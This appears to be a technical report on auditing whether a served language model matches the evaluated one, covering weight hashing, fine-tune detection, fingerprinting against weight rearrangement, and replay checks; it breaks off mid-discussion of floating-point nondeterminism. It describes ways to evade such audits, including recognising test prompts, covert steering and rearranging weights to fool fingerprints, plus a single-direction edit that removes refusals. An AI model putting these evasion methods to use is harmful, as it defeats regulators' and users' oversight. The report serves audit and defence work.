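# Verifying which AI model is actually deployed, from its weights and internal statistics

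## What an auditor has to show, and what the auditor can see

Verifying a deployed AI model means checking that the model answering requests under a given name is the one somebody evaluated earlier under that name. This needs checking because most people use large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, over a network, while a company, called the provider, runs the model on its own computers. A user sends a text and a model name to an endpoint, the network address where the provider takes requests, and gets a text back. The provider decides which model runs under each name, and the returned text doesn't prove which model produced it.

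Evaluations lose much of their value if the deployed model is not the one that was tested. A safety institute may spend weeks measuring whether a model can help with cyberattacks, and a regulator may allow its release based on the result, but the result holds only for the model the institute tested. The reference model is that tested model, as recorded, and the served model is the one that answers users' queries. The auditor is whoever checks that the two are the same, such as a regulator, an evaluator, a customer or a treaty inspector.

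In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download, and advertised a place near the top of LMArena, a website that ranks models by asking people to vote between pairs of anonymous answers. The version on LMArena was a different model, which Meta had tuned for conversation and which people could not download. Meta's announcement did include the word "experimental". The downloadable model ranked far lower once LMArena added it to the list, so people who had chosen Maverick for its advertised ranking had relied on a different model's score.

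### From weights to an answer

A language model consists of weights, which are billions of learned numbers, and an architecture, which is the fixed sequence of operations that uses them. To answer a prompt, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers. A stack of layers then transforms these lists by multiplying them by weights and mixing information between tokens. The intermediate numbers, called activations, depend on the text, while the weights stay the same from one request to the next.

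At the end of the stack the computer multiplies the last activations by one more block of weights and gets a score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which the user or provider sets. The log-probability of a token is the logarithm of pᵢ. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token. In greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable token instead.

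The number of requests an auditor needs to detect a small change in a model depends on which of these numbers the auditor can see. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at T = 1 are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, and the first token's log-probability is −0.408. If a little further training lowers the first logit to 1.9, that token's probability falls to 64.3% and its log-probability to −0.442. An auditor who sees only the output token would have to repeat the prompt about 3,500 times for an 80% chance of detecting this change with a 5% false-alarm rate. One request can be enough if the auditor sees the log-probability and numerical noise is well below 0.03.

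The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. The weights and settings therefore fix a distribution P(y | x) over the possible answers y to each prompt x. An evaluation samples from this distribution, and an auditor has to compare the distribution with another one.

A deployed service includes more than the model's weights. The provider puts a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the user's text, and a chat template marks where each speaker's turn begins. The provider also limits the sampling settings, picks the numerical precision, and may run classifiers that block a request or pass it to another model. All of this together is the serving configuration. Kind (2025), in *What Does Verifiable Inference Get You?*, writes the output as O = M_P(I), where a model M with parameters P (such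 as the temperature) is applied to an input I. A provider can make unseen changes to the input before it reaches the model, the parameters, the model, or the output on its way back, and a check of the model's identity covers only the model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows how much can depend on the other three. Testers found that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat application. An auditor who confirmed the weights behind another endpoint would still not know whether that endpoint included the change.

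### The claim as a null hypothesis

Statisticians test a claim by assuming that it is true and asking how surprising the data would then be. The assumption is the null hypothesis. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, give one for served models, with prompts x drawn from a distribution π:

H₀: P_served(y | x) = P_ref(y | x) for all x drawn from π

The alternative hypothesis, H₁, is that the two distributions differ for some x. The false-alarm rate is the probability that a test rejects H₀ when the provider is honest, and the auditor fixes it in advance, often at 5%. Power is the probability that the test rejects H₀ when the provider has changed the model. It depends on what the provider changed and on how many answers the auditor collects. Cai and colleagues ran one text-comparison test at a 5% false-alarm rate against low-precision copies of smaller models.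 Its power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, about the same as raising the alarm at random 5% of the time.

When such a test raises no alarm, the auditor can therefore rule out only the changes that the test had high power to detect, and only if the auditor has measured that power.

The exact equality in H₀ is also false for honest providers. Computers round when they do arithmetic, and different chips and programs add numbers in different orders, so identical weights produce slightly different logits. Cai and colleagues ran two open models on their own machines with greedy decoding and sent the same 100 prompts to commercial services that offered those models. The outputs never matched exactly. A usable null hypothesis therefore needs a tolerance. The auditor sets it by measuring how much honest copies of the reference model differ from each other, and counts only larger differences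 as evidence against H₀.

The choice of π is harder and matters more to the audit. The test will miss a change that affects only prompts outside π, however many answers the auditor collects. If π is ordinary traffic, very few of the prompts will be requests for help with a weapon, which are the kind of request a safety evaluation is mostly about.

### How the claim fails

The simplest failure is that the provider answers with a different model. Cai and colleagues say the main motive is saving money, since a provider that charges for the Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters (weights) can run the one with 70 billion for much less. A more innocent reason they mention is that a provider under heavy load may send requests to whichever variant is less busy.

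Quantization, storing the weights at lower numerical precision, also saves money and is harder to detect. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Cai and colleagues measured 78.17% for Llama 3 70B and 77.84% for an 8-bit copy of it. Whether such a copy violates the claim depends on what the auditor recorded as the reference. Some developers now release weights that are at low precision from the start. For example, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, from the maintainers of vLLM, a program for running language models, describes a model whose weights are a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. Such a model has no full-precision original to use as the reference, so the auditor needs the exact released files.

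A fine-tune, meaning further training of the same model, usually changes the weights only slightly, but it can change behaviour a lot. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) reports that on 31 July 2026 the Chinese developer replaced the model behind the name deepseek-v4-flash, while users went on sending the same request. The new model had the same architecture and size and was "only re-post-trained", meaning that DeepSeek had redone the later training stages that shape how a model responds. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that the April preview scored 40 and the July model scored 50 on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from nine evaluations.

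Six weeks later DeepSeek retired that model too and routed its name to V4.1 Flash, which has a new architecture and 552 billion parameters instead of 284 billion. Someone who evaluated "deepseek-v4-flash" in June, August and October would have evaluated three different models. Although DeepSeek announced each change, the name in a request still can't replace a record of the weights.

In the same September launch notice, DeepSeek (2026) said that from 14 September it would also send all requests for V4 Pro, its larger model, to V4.1 Flash. Users objected, and DeepSeek kept V4 Pro running, reversing the plan before it took effect (Yotta Labs, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing*, 2026). The replacement was cheaper but not weaker on every test. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4.1 Flash scored below V4 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge (36.8 against 42.7), and above it on CyberGym,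 a test of skill with software vulnerabilities (88.1 against 83.3). If a regulator had cleared V4 Pro on its hacking ability, the switch would have put a model more capable of hacking under the same name, at a lower price. Safety auditors therefore need to consider substitutes with greater dangerous capabilities, as well as those that cheat customers out of quality.

An intruder, or an employee acting alone, can alter the stored weights without the provider's knowledge. The auditor still tests the same hypothesis, but the provider here wants the answer as much as the auditor does and will give the auditor access to its files. This report discusses the tampering incident at the AI company Prime Intellect later, with the detection of unannounced fine-tunes.

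Changing the system prompt changes a model's answers but not its weights. It also defeats the most obvious check, asking the model what it is. Cai and colleagues gave models from the Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families a system prompt stating that they were LLaMA, from Meta, and the accuracy of identifying them by asking dropped sharply for all of them. Even without that prompt, the replies gave at best the model's family and developer. The models answered questions about their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time.

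Finally, the provider may substitute on some requests only. If a share p of requests reaches the reference model and the rest go to an alternative, the auditor samples from a mixture:

P_served(y | x) = p · P_ref(y | x) + (1 − p) · P_alt(y | x)

As p, the probability that a query goes to the reference model, approaches 1, the mixture becomes hard to tell from the reference. A dishonest provider can avoid detection more effectively than with a random split by recognising well-known test questions, answering those with the reference model and using the cheaper model for all other queries.

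### Routing under one name: Claude Fable 5

Some services now routinely and openly route certain requests to a different model, and Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented example. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, which has the same weights but was restricted to vetted partners. Fable 5 adds classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for requests on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. In Anthropic's own applications, a flagged request goes to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions. Developers who connect their own software get a refusal with a stated reason unless they opt in to the fallback.

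*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, collects far higher rates from outside testers. Artificial Analysis saw the fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its index, and on about 35% of those in Agents' Last Exam, a set of long practical tasks. Vals AI, another testing firm, had nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions refused. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% with Opus 4.8 filling in for the refusals and at 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. The weights and the name stayed the same throughout, so the prompts alone moved the substitution rate, which is π in the null hypothesis, from a few per cent to almost all.

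Even with disclosure, evaluators had to search the logs to tell the two models apart, because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch in a separate log entry and left the answer text unmarked. The routing rules have since changed. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5, while flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic updated the biology classifier on its own platforms in August 2026, with the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow, so for a while the same model name had different routing rules depending on where a customer bought it.

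At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that users could not see, which covered requests about building frontier language models. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes the original wording, which Anthropic later removed. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective by modifying the prompt, adding steering vectors (which push the model's activations in a particular direction) or using parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which attaches a small set of extra trained weights. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers protested within hours, and that Anthropic apologised and switched to a visible fallback.

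Anthropic had estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. An auditor drawing prompts at random from ordinary traffic would need roughly 10,000 of them for a 95% chance of including at least one affected request, and would then have to recognise a weakened answer among 10,000 normal ones. Asking about training infrastructure would have triggered the safeguard immediately, but the auditor would have had to think of that topic. Comparing the main weight files would have revealed nothing wrong, since none of the three methods has to change them.

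Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* concludes from the episode that a company can leave its training aims untouched and still change how the model answers on one topic, or to one demographic group or one person. An auditor testing from their own account would not see a change aimed at other accounts. Forethought proposes that companies publish a "system spec" covering the whole deployed system and pledge not to use hidden interventions, but concedes that such pledges protect the public only weakly until third parties can verify them. A published spec is more immediately useful to an auditor because it defines what P_ref is supposed to include, and without that definition nobody can tell a declared fallback from a breach.

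### Derived from the model, or unchanged

Testing whether one model is derived from another is different from testing whether a model is unchanged, but people often treat a method for one as if it did the other. A developer who suspects that a competitor has copied its weights needs to test for derivation. The copier has probably trained the model further, so the developer needs a trait that survives fine-tuning. An auditor checking that a provider still deploys the model that was evaluated earlier needs a trait that changes when the model is fine-tuned.

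An auditor measures some trait s(M) of a model M. To show that another model was derived from M, the auditor needs s to stay nearly the same in every model fine-tuned from M and to differ in models trained separately. To show that M is unchanged, the auditor needs s to change with any change to the weights. No single trait can serve both purposes, because a fine-tuned copy should match M in the test for derivation but not in the test for change.

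Altering one weight in a model's file completely changes its cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the file. A matching hash is therefore excellent evidence that the file is unchanged, but hashes can't expose a copier who changes a single weight. Writing style is much less sensitive to changes in the weights. In earlier work that Cai and colleagues cite, trained classifiers told the texts of different models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models of the same series about 80% of the time. When Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to separate four models from their own quantized copies, accuracy stayed around 50%, the level expected from guessing. A classifier that attributes an answer to Llama 3 70B has thus recognised the model's family, but the provider may have changed the weights considerably.

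DeepSeek's July replacement for V4 Flash should pass a test of whether it derives from the original but fail a test of whether it is unchanged. So should a fine-tune that removes a model's refusals, which is the case a regulator would most want to catch. A derivation test can therefore accept a model with important changes. A strict test for change would catch them, but it would also flag a harmless difference in storage format. Statistical tests can't determine which changes void an evaluation, so the regulator has to decide that beforehand and write it down alongside the reference model's record.

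### What each kind of access allows

What an auditor can test depends on what the provider, or the law, lets the auditor see.

| Access | What the auditor receives | What it allows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Answers from the endpoint | Comparing samples of answers with the reference model's; good against a different model | Quantization, light fine-tunes, rare routing, a provider that recognises test prompts |
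| Log-probabilities | The text plus the log-probabilities of the chosen token or of the likeliest few | Comparing numbers token by token, with far fewer requests | Requests that the auditor did not send; a provider can also stop returning the numbers |
| Activations | Intermediate numbers, or a digest of them, saved while the model answered | Running the same text through the reference model and tying a particular answer to particular weights | Answers for which the provider saved nothing; differences within the tolerance for rounding |
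| Weight files | The stored weights, or a hash of them | Exact comparison, down to a single number | Whether the endpoint uses those files; system prompt, classifiers, routing |
| Hardware | An attestation, a statement signed by the chip about the code and data it has loaded | Tying the running program and its weights to the record | Requests that go to other machines; the honesty of the chip's manufacturer |

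Log-probabilities are much harder to get than text. Of eleven services that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025, four returned none, two returned only the chosen token's, and five returned those of the top five or top twenty tokens. Providers have a good reason to withhold them, because the numbers that help an auditor recognise a model also help competitors learn about it. After researchers showed that they could reconstruct a model's full logits through a setting for biasing particular tokens, several large providers removed or restricted the setting.

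Most of these comparisons also need the reference model. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model to produce reference numbers. For a closed model, an outside auditor depends on answers saved during the evaluation or on a copy that the developer keeps available. An auditor who uses the copy would also need a way to verify that it is the right one.

The rows of the table are not cumulative. An inspector with the weight files would find Fable 5 and Mythos 5 identical and could not tell which one answers a question on virology. A tester who sees only text has the least precise method, but is the only one who observes what users get after the system prompt, classifiers and routing have taken effect. Holding a provider to an evaluation therefore takes at least one check on the weights and another at the endpoint.

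## Recording the evaluated weights and comparing them with the deployed files

An auditor can compare the deployed files only with a record of the evaluated weights. The evaluator should make that record on the day of the evaluation, from the copy of the model that the tests ran on.

The common cryptographic hash function SHA-256 produces a 256-bit (32-byte) hash from a file of any size, and nobody knows how to construct a different file with the same hash. An evaluator can therefore record the hash of several hundred gigabytes of weights and use it to recognise the same weights years later.

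### Hashing the numbers instead of the file

Hashing the weight file as it stands causes false alarms. The file holds a header as well as the weights, and developers usually split a large model over many files. If an engineer loads the model and saves it again with newer software, the header, the split or the order of the tensors (blocks of weights, such as matrices) may change. The file's hash then changes too, even though every weight is the same.

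The evaluator can avoid this by hashing each tensor separately, after putting its numbers in a fixed order, and then sorting the tensors by name. A Merkle tree joins the results into one value:

leaf = H(name, shape, number format, numbers)

parent = H(left child, right child)

Here H is the hash function. The leaves are hashed in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one value remains, the root. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters has nine tensors in each of its 32 layers and three more outside them, so the tree has 291 leaves and nine levels of pairing. If the roots match, all 291 tensors match. If they differ, the inspector can go down the tree to find which tensors changed. A provider can also prove that a single tensor belongs to the recorded model by showing that tensor and at most nine hashes, without revealing the other tensors.

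The evaluator has to write down the remaining choices. Serving programs rename tensors, and some join three matrices into one to save time, so the inspector needs a rule for undoing these changes before hashing. The inspector can exactly recover 16-bit numbers stored in a 32-bit format, but converting 32-bit numbers to 16 bits rounds them, which produces a different set of weights.

The record should also include the tokenizer (the program and vocabulary that cut text into tokens), the chat template, the system prompt, the sampling settings and the precision of the arithmetic. If someone swaps two entries in the tokenizer's vocabulary, the same weights receive different inputs. The record should also contain the code that defines the architecture and a list of every extra file the serving program loads. Without that list, a provider could leave the main weights unchanged and load a small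 fine-tune beside them undetected.

### Signatures

Someone who can replace the weights may also be able to replace the published hash, so the record needs a signature. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released the first stable version of a library for signing models. Google, which developed the library with NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer, recommends using it with Sigstore, a service that ties each signature to a login identity and records the signature in a public log. If a developer signed one model for the evaluator and another for customers, both signatures would be in the log.

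The project later turned its format into a specification, which NVIDIA has adopted for its model catalogue. HiddenLayer says the specification covers models of any format and size, spread over any number of files. It also warns against relying too heavily on a valid signature. In the SolarWinds attack, software libraries with a hidden backdoor went undetected for months, partly because they carried a valid certificate.

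The developer's signature shows that the developer released the files, but not that the evaluator tested them. DeepSeek, for example, could have signed both the April and July versions of V4 Flash. For an audit, the evaluator should therefore sign the Merkle root of the model it tested, together with the date and the rest of the record.

A matching, signed file does not show that the provider uses it to answer requests. A provider can keep the evaluated weights on a disk, let an inspector hash them, and serve another model from another machine. Tying the hash to the running service requires special hardware or a proof about each answer, which a later section covers. File comparison can still rule out tampering in storage and, when the files differ, show how they differ.

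### Reading a mismatch

Two different hashes tell the inspector that at least one bit changed. To learn more, the inspector needs both sets of weights, and subtracts one from the other, tensor by tensor:

ΔW = W_deployed − W_reference

Three properties of ΔW are useful. Its size is ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Its location is the list of tensors where it is nonzero. Its rank is the number of linearly independent rows, so if every row is a multiple of one row, the rank is 1.

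Rank matters because it depends on how the developer fine-tuned the model. A low-rank adapter, which is a popular and low-cost method, leaves W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W, so ΔW = BA has low rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, the developer trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, and ΔW then normally has full rank.

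In this example, a reference matrix with the rows (0.83, −0.41, 0.27), (−0.12, 0.56, −0.94) and (0.35, 0.78, 0.09) has three altered copies. One is quantized, with each weight rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.25.

| Change | Rows of ΔW | Size | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | (−0.08, −0.09, −0.02), (0.12, −0.06, −0.06), (−0.10, −0.03, −0.09) | 13.9% | 3 |
| Low-rank adapter | (0.02, 0.01, −0.01), (−0.04, −0.02, 0.02), (0.06, 0.03, −0.03) | 5.4% | 1 |
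| Full fine-tune | (0.02, −0.01, 0), (0.01, 0.03, −0.02), (−0.01, 0.01, 0.02) | 2.9% | 3 |

The adapter is detectable because it has low rank. Its lower rows are −2 and 3 times the top row, so its rank is 1. In a real model, the provider usually merges the adapter into 16-bit weights, and rounding adds faint full-rank noise. The inspector therefore computes the singular values of ΔW, which measure the strength of the independent patterns that make it up, and looks for a sharp drop after the first 16 or so.

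Quantization and full fine-tuning both produce a full-rank difference from the reference weights here, but the quantized weights all lie on a grid, and no entry has moved by more than half a grid step. The inspector can confirm that quantization explains the difference by quantizing the reference model in the same way, which should reproduce the deployed weights exactly.

This also works when a provider fine-tunes first and quantizes afterwards. Adding the adapter from the table and then rounding gives the same matrix as rounding the reference alone, except in two of the nine entries. The entry that was −0.12 in the reference becomes −0.25 instead of 0, and the entry that was 0.35 becomes 0.5 instead of 0.25. Both differ from the rounded reference by a full step, which rounding the reference alone cannot produce. An inspector who looked only at the size of ΔW would have attributed the whole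 difference to quantization.

The largest change in the table is also the most benign. A change's size, location and rank help the inspector decide what happened and whom to ask, but they are poor guides to harm. Determining whether a fine-tune made the model more dangerous requires a new evaluation.

### Rearranged weights

Subtracting one model's weights from the other's assumes that the weight in a given position has the same function in both models. This assumption can be false even when the two models give identical answers.

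Each layer of a language model has a feed-forward block, which multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in between are called hidden units. Suppose a block has two of them, with incoming weights 2 and −1 and outgoing weights 3 and 5, and its function replaces negative numbers with zero. An input of 1 gives 2 × 3 + 0 × 5 = 6. Swapping the two units changes all four stored weights, so that the incoming ones are −1 and 2 and the outgoing ones are 5 and 3, but the block still gives the same output for every input.

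Such a change is called a symmetry of the model. One symmetry is permutation, which reorders the hidden units. A block with 14,336 of them, as in Llama 3.1 8B, has 14,336! possible orders. Rescaling a unit, for example by doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones, also leaves the output unchanged. The lists of numbers that pass between layers can be rotated too, as long as every matrix applied to them undoes the rotation. After any large change of this kind, ΔW looks as it would for two unrelated models.

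Someone who copied a model might rearrange its weights to hide the theft. A provider may have honest reasons to do so, since some quantization methods first rotate the weights to spread out extreme values. In both cases, the inspector needs a property that the rearrangement does not change.

*HuRef* (2023), an early method, starts from the observation that later training barely changes the direction of the single long vector formed by all of a model's weights. Zeng, Wang and colleagues found that the cosine similarity (where 1 means the same direction) between LLaMA and models fine-tuned from it stayed high, while for separately trained models it was almost zero. When they trained a model to push its weights away from the original direction, its abilities quickly deteriorated.

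Since a permutation also turns the vector, Zeng and colleagues multiplied certain matrices together so that the rearrangements cancel. One of their three products uses the token embeddings X (the lists of numbers that stand for the tokens) and the query and key matrices W_Q and W_K, which determine how much each token draws on the others. Let P be a permutation of the embedding's dimensions and C any invertible matrix:

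(XP)(PᵀW_Q C)(C⁻¹W_KᵀP)(PᵀXᵀ) = X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ

Each P cancels with its inverse Pᵀ, and C cancels with C⁻¹, so the right-hand side is the same for the original and the disguised model. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a comparison on 48 derived models in which HuRef identified the correct base model every time.

But HuRef does not cancel every symmetry. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) applied a rotation to Llama 2 7B and gave new values to its normalisation weights, which rescale activations between blocks and which HuRef's products leave out. The altered model gave the same answers as the original, but HuRef's three similarity scores for the pair fell to between 0.08 and 0.10, about the same as for unrelated models.

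### Testing for a common origin

Zhu and colleagues proposed a hypothesis test instead of a similarity score. Their null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights. A small p-value means that a resemblance at least this strong would be unlikely if the null hypothesis were true, so it is evidence that the models are related. In the auditor's test in the previous section, by contrast, rejecting the null hypothesis meant that the model had changed.

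The test relies on permutation symmetry. The order of the hidden units is arbitrary before training, and ordinary training treats all units alike, so training is just as likely to produce a shuffled copy of a model as the model itself. If two models are unrelated, unit 17 in one is therefore no more likely to resemble unit 17 in the other than unit 4,012. The test shuffles one model's units 99 times and checks whether the original order matches the other model more closely than all 99 shuffled orders do. For unrelated models, this would happen by chance one time in a hundred.

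To reach much smaller p-values without billions of shuffles, Zhu and colleagues pair each unit of one model with the most similar available unit of the other. In related models, a unit usually pairs with the unit that has the same index, such as unit 17 with unit 17. They then compute the rank correlation between the indices of the paired units, convert it to a p-value and combine the p-values of all layers.

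They ran this on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. For each of the 69 related pairs, the p-value was below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest number their software could represent at full precision. The related models included Llemma, which was trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2. Comparing the models' output probabilities worked much worse. By that measure, Llama 2 differed more from CodeLlama, which descends from it, than from the first Llama, which was trained separately.

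Shuffling the units after fine-tuning defeats this version. Zhu and colleagues therefore built another, which uses the two incoming matrices, called gate and up, in the feed-forward blocks of most current models. Anyone shuffling the units has to shuffle the rows of both matrices in the same way. The test pairs the two models' units once by their gate activations and once by their up activations, and measures whether the two pairings agree. It detected the disguised Llama 2 that had defeated HuRef, and could still detect a fine-tune after they had retrained any one of its feed-forward blocks from scratch. Nobody has proved that its p-values are exact, but on 141 pairs of unrelated models they were spread about evenly between 0 and 1, as exact p-values would be.

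Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, try to recover the rearrangement itself. They compute the rotation that best maps one model's embeddings onto the other's, then the permutation P closest to that rotation Ũ. The trace T = Tr(PŨᵀ) measures how well the two agree, and is at most n, the number of embedding dimensions. For unrelated models

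p ≤ n! · exp(−T² / 2)

approximately, where the factor n! pays for having searched through all permutations. They tried it on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has n = 896, after throwing away its embeddings and training new ones with a different tokenizer. After 1.64 billion tokens T was 94.5. Then T²/2 is about 4,465, less than the logarithm of 896! (about 5,199), so the bound exceeds 1 and there is no evidence of a relationship. After 12 billion tokens T had reached 325.9 and the p-value about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶.

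### The Pangu dispute

Much simpler statistics can also reveal a common origin, but the strength of the evidence is harder to judge. On 4 July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu is a 72-billion-parameter mixture of experts, meaning each token passes through only some of its feed-forward blocks. The group alleged "upcycling", in which a developer copies an ordinary model's weights into a larger mixture of experts and continues training.

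The method takes a few lines of code. The paper behind the accusation is *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), by Yoon, Chun and colleagues. They computed the standard deviation of the weights in each layer's query, key, value and output matrices, which gave four curves over the depth of each model. They rescaled each curve to mean 0 and variance 1, stretched the shorter curves when two models differed in depth, and correlated one model's curves with the other's.

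The four correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, with an average of 0.927. Among twelve models, most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also checked models known to descend from others, including a mixture-of-experts model that the Qwen team had upcycled from a smaller one, and the curves stayed very similar. The feed-forward matrices of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B also matched closely.

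Huawei's research lab denied the charge the next day, stating that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). zhangxinyue (2025) reported that the accusers had also pointed to a Qwen team copyright notice in Huawei's published code. According to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, Huawei answered that it had properly licensed and marked all open-source components, and HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub. The notice is evidence of shared code, which is common and legal, but it provides little evidence about the weights.

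The statistical case also has weaknesses. Twelve models make only 66 pairs, a small sample for judging how rare 0.927 is. Each curve has 48 points, one per layer of Qwen2.5-14B, but fewer independent observations because neighbouring layers resemble each other. Correlations within the Qwen family already ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. And no theory predicts how similar the curves of two separately trained models should be, whereas Zhu and colleagues can derive the expected similarity for the order of hidden units.

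On the other hand, the method does well on models already known to be related or unrelated. Zhang and Goldstein tested several methods on LeaFBench, a benchmark of such models. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, the attention statistics identified 99.2% of related pairs, HuRef identified 94.3%, and Zhang and Goldstein's own method identified all of them. The 0.927 is therefore good reason for suspicion but not proof. In the February 2026 version of their paper, Zhang and Goldstein still list Pangu among models of "unclear origin".

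Cisco has since packaged tests of this kind for general use in its Model Provenance Kit, released on 1 May 2026. The kit combines file metadata, tokenizer similarity and signals from the weights. It can compare two models or search a database for a model's closest relative. AI Beat notes that the database covers base models but not the hundreds of thousands of fine-tunes made from them, and that Cisco did not publish its method with the kit. The kit also needs the weights, so a customer with only an endpoint cannot use it.

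### Related is not unchanged

These are all tests of whether one model was derived from another, so a fine-tuned copy should pass them. In *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Prasad and colleagues describe each weight matrix by how quickly its largest eigenvalues fall off, which permutation, rotation and rescaling do not change. Llama 3.1 scores about 2.85, and so does Tulu 3, which other developers made from Llama 3.1 by extensive further training. In *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026), He, Chen and colleagues present their fingerprint's stability under instruction tuning, quantization and pruning (deleting some of the weights) as a strength.

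A fine-tune that matters to a regulator can change the weights far less than these. One known way to stop a model from refusing requests is to remove a single direction from the matrices that write to its activations. In a matrix with 4,096 directions of similar strength, this removes about 1/4,096 of the squared weights. The relative change is 1/64, or 1.6%, and the cosine similarity with the original is √(1 − 1/4096) = 0.9999. HuRef would correctly classify the result as a descendant of the original, and a threshold loose enough to accept ordinary fine-tunes would not flag it. Subtracting the original weights from the deployed ones reveals the edit as a rank-1 difference in each edited matrix.

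A model can be damaged much more heavily and still pass a test of descent. Zhang and Goldstein added random noise to the embeddings of Llama 3.2 3B, in an amount as large as the embeddings. The model's MMLU score fell from 54.1% to 26.0%, close to guessing, while their trace stayed at 99.2% of its maximum. Zhu and colleagues also note that their tests cannot distinguish a fine-tune of the reference model from a sibling that shares an ancestor with it. A provider who evaluated one fine-tune of Llama and deployed another would pass these tests.

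Descent tests can still help an auditor in two ways. If the deployed weights look nothing like the reference, a test can distinguish a rearranged copy from a different model. If they are a copy, a method that recovers the permutation or rotation lets the auditor undo it and subtract again, after which any fine-tune shows up in ΔW as before. Zhang and Goldstein caution that their method may miss some combinations of rearrangements. A regulator can avoid most of this work by requiring providers to keep the recorded layout, or to hand over the exact transformation whenever they change it, and by counting any other layout as a mismatch.

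## Re-running answers and comparing activations and tokens

An auditor who has the reference model can also test which model answered a particular request, something a file comparison can't show. In a replay check, the auditor runs the provider's answer through the reference model and compares the resulting numbers with those the provider saved while answering.

For each request, the provider logs the prompt tokens (including the system prompt and chat template), the answer tokens and the sampling settings. It also saves a compact record of the activations, usually from the last layer. The provider must hand over this record before it learns which answers the auditor will check. Otherwise it could compute genuine records for only those answers.

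The auditor then picks an answer, appends it to its prompt and runs the reference model over the whole text in one pass. Because the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that position, this pass gives the same activations the reference model would have had while generating the answer, apart from rounding. The auditor computes the same kind of compact record from these activations and compares it with the original record.

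Checking a finished answer by re-running the model is faster than generating it. During generation, called decoding, the computer fetches the weights from memory again for every new token. Checking takes a single pass over the existing text, called prefill, which processes all the tokens together. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reports that this is up to 100 times faster, while *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that three to five times is common in practice.

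The auditor feeds the provider's tokens into the reference model instead of letting it generate its own answer. This keeps the two runs comparable at every position. Otherwise, even two runs of the same model could choose different tokens at some point and continue different texts from there.

### Why honest runs differ

Computers store most numbers in floating point, as a few significant digits (the mantissa) and an exponent. With three digits, 1,230 is 1.23 × 10³. Adding 4 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. The result thus depends on the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab's September 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme case, in which adding eight numbers whose true total is zero in random orders gave 102 different totals.

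Each number in a language model's matrix products is a sum of thousands of terms. A graphics chip splits the sum into parts, adds them up in parallel and combines the results. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times, it got identical bits every time. This is evidence against a common explanation for varying answers, which was that the parts finish in a random order.

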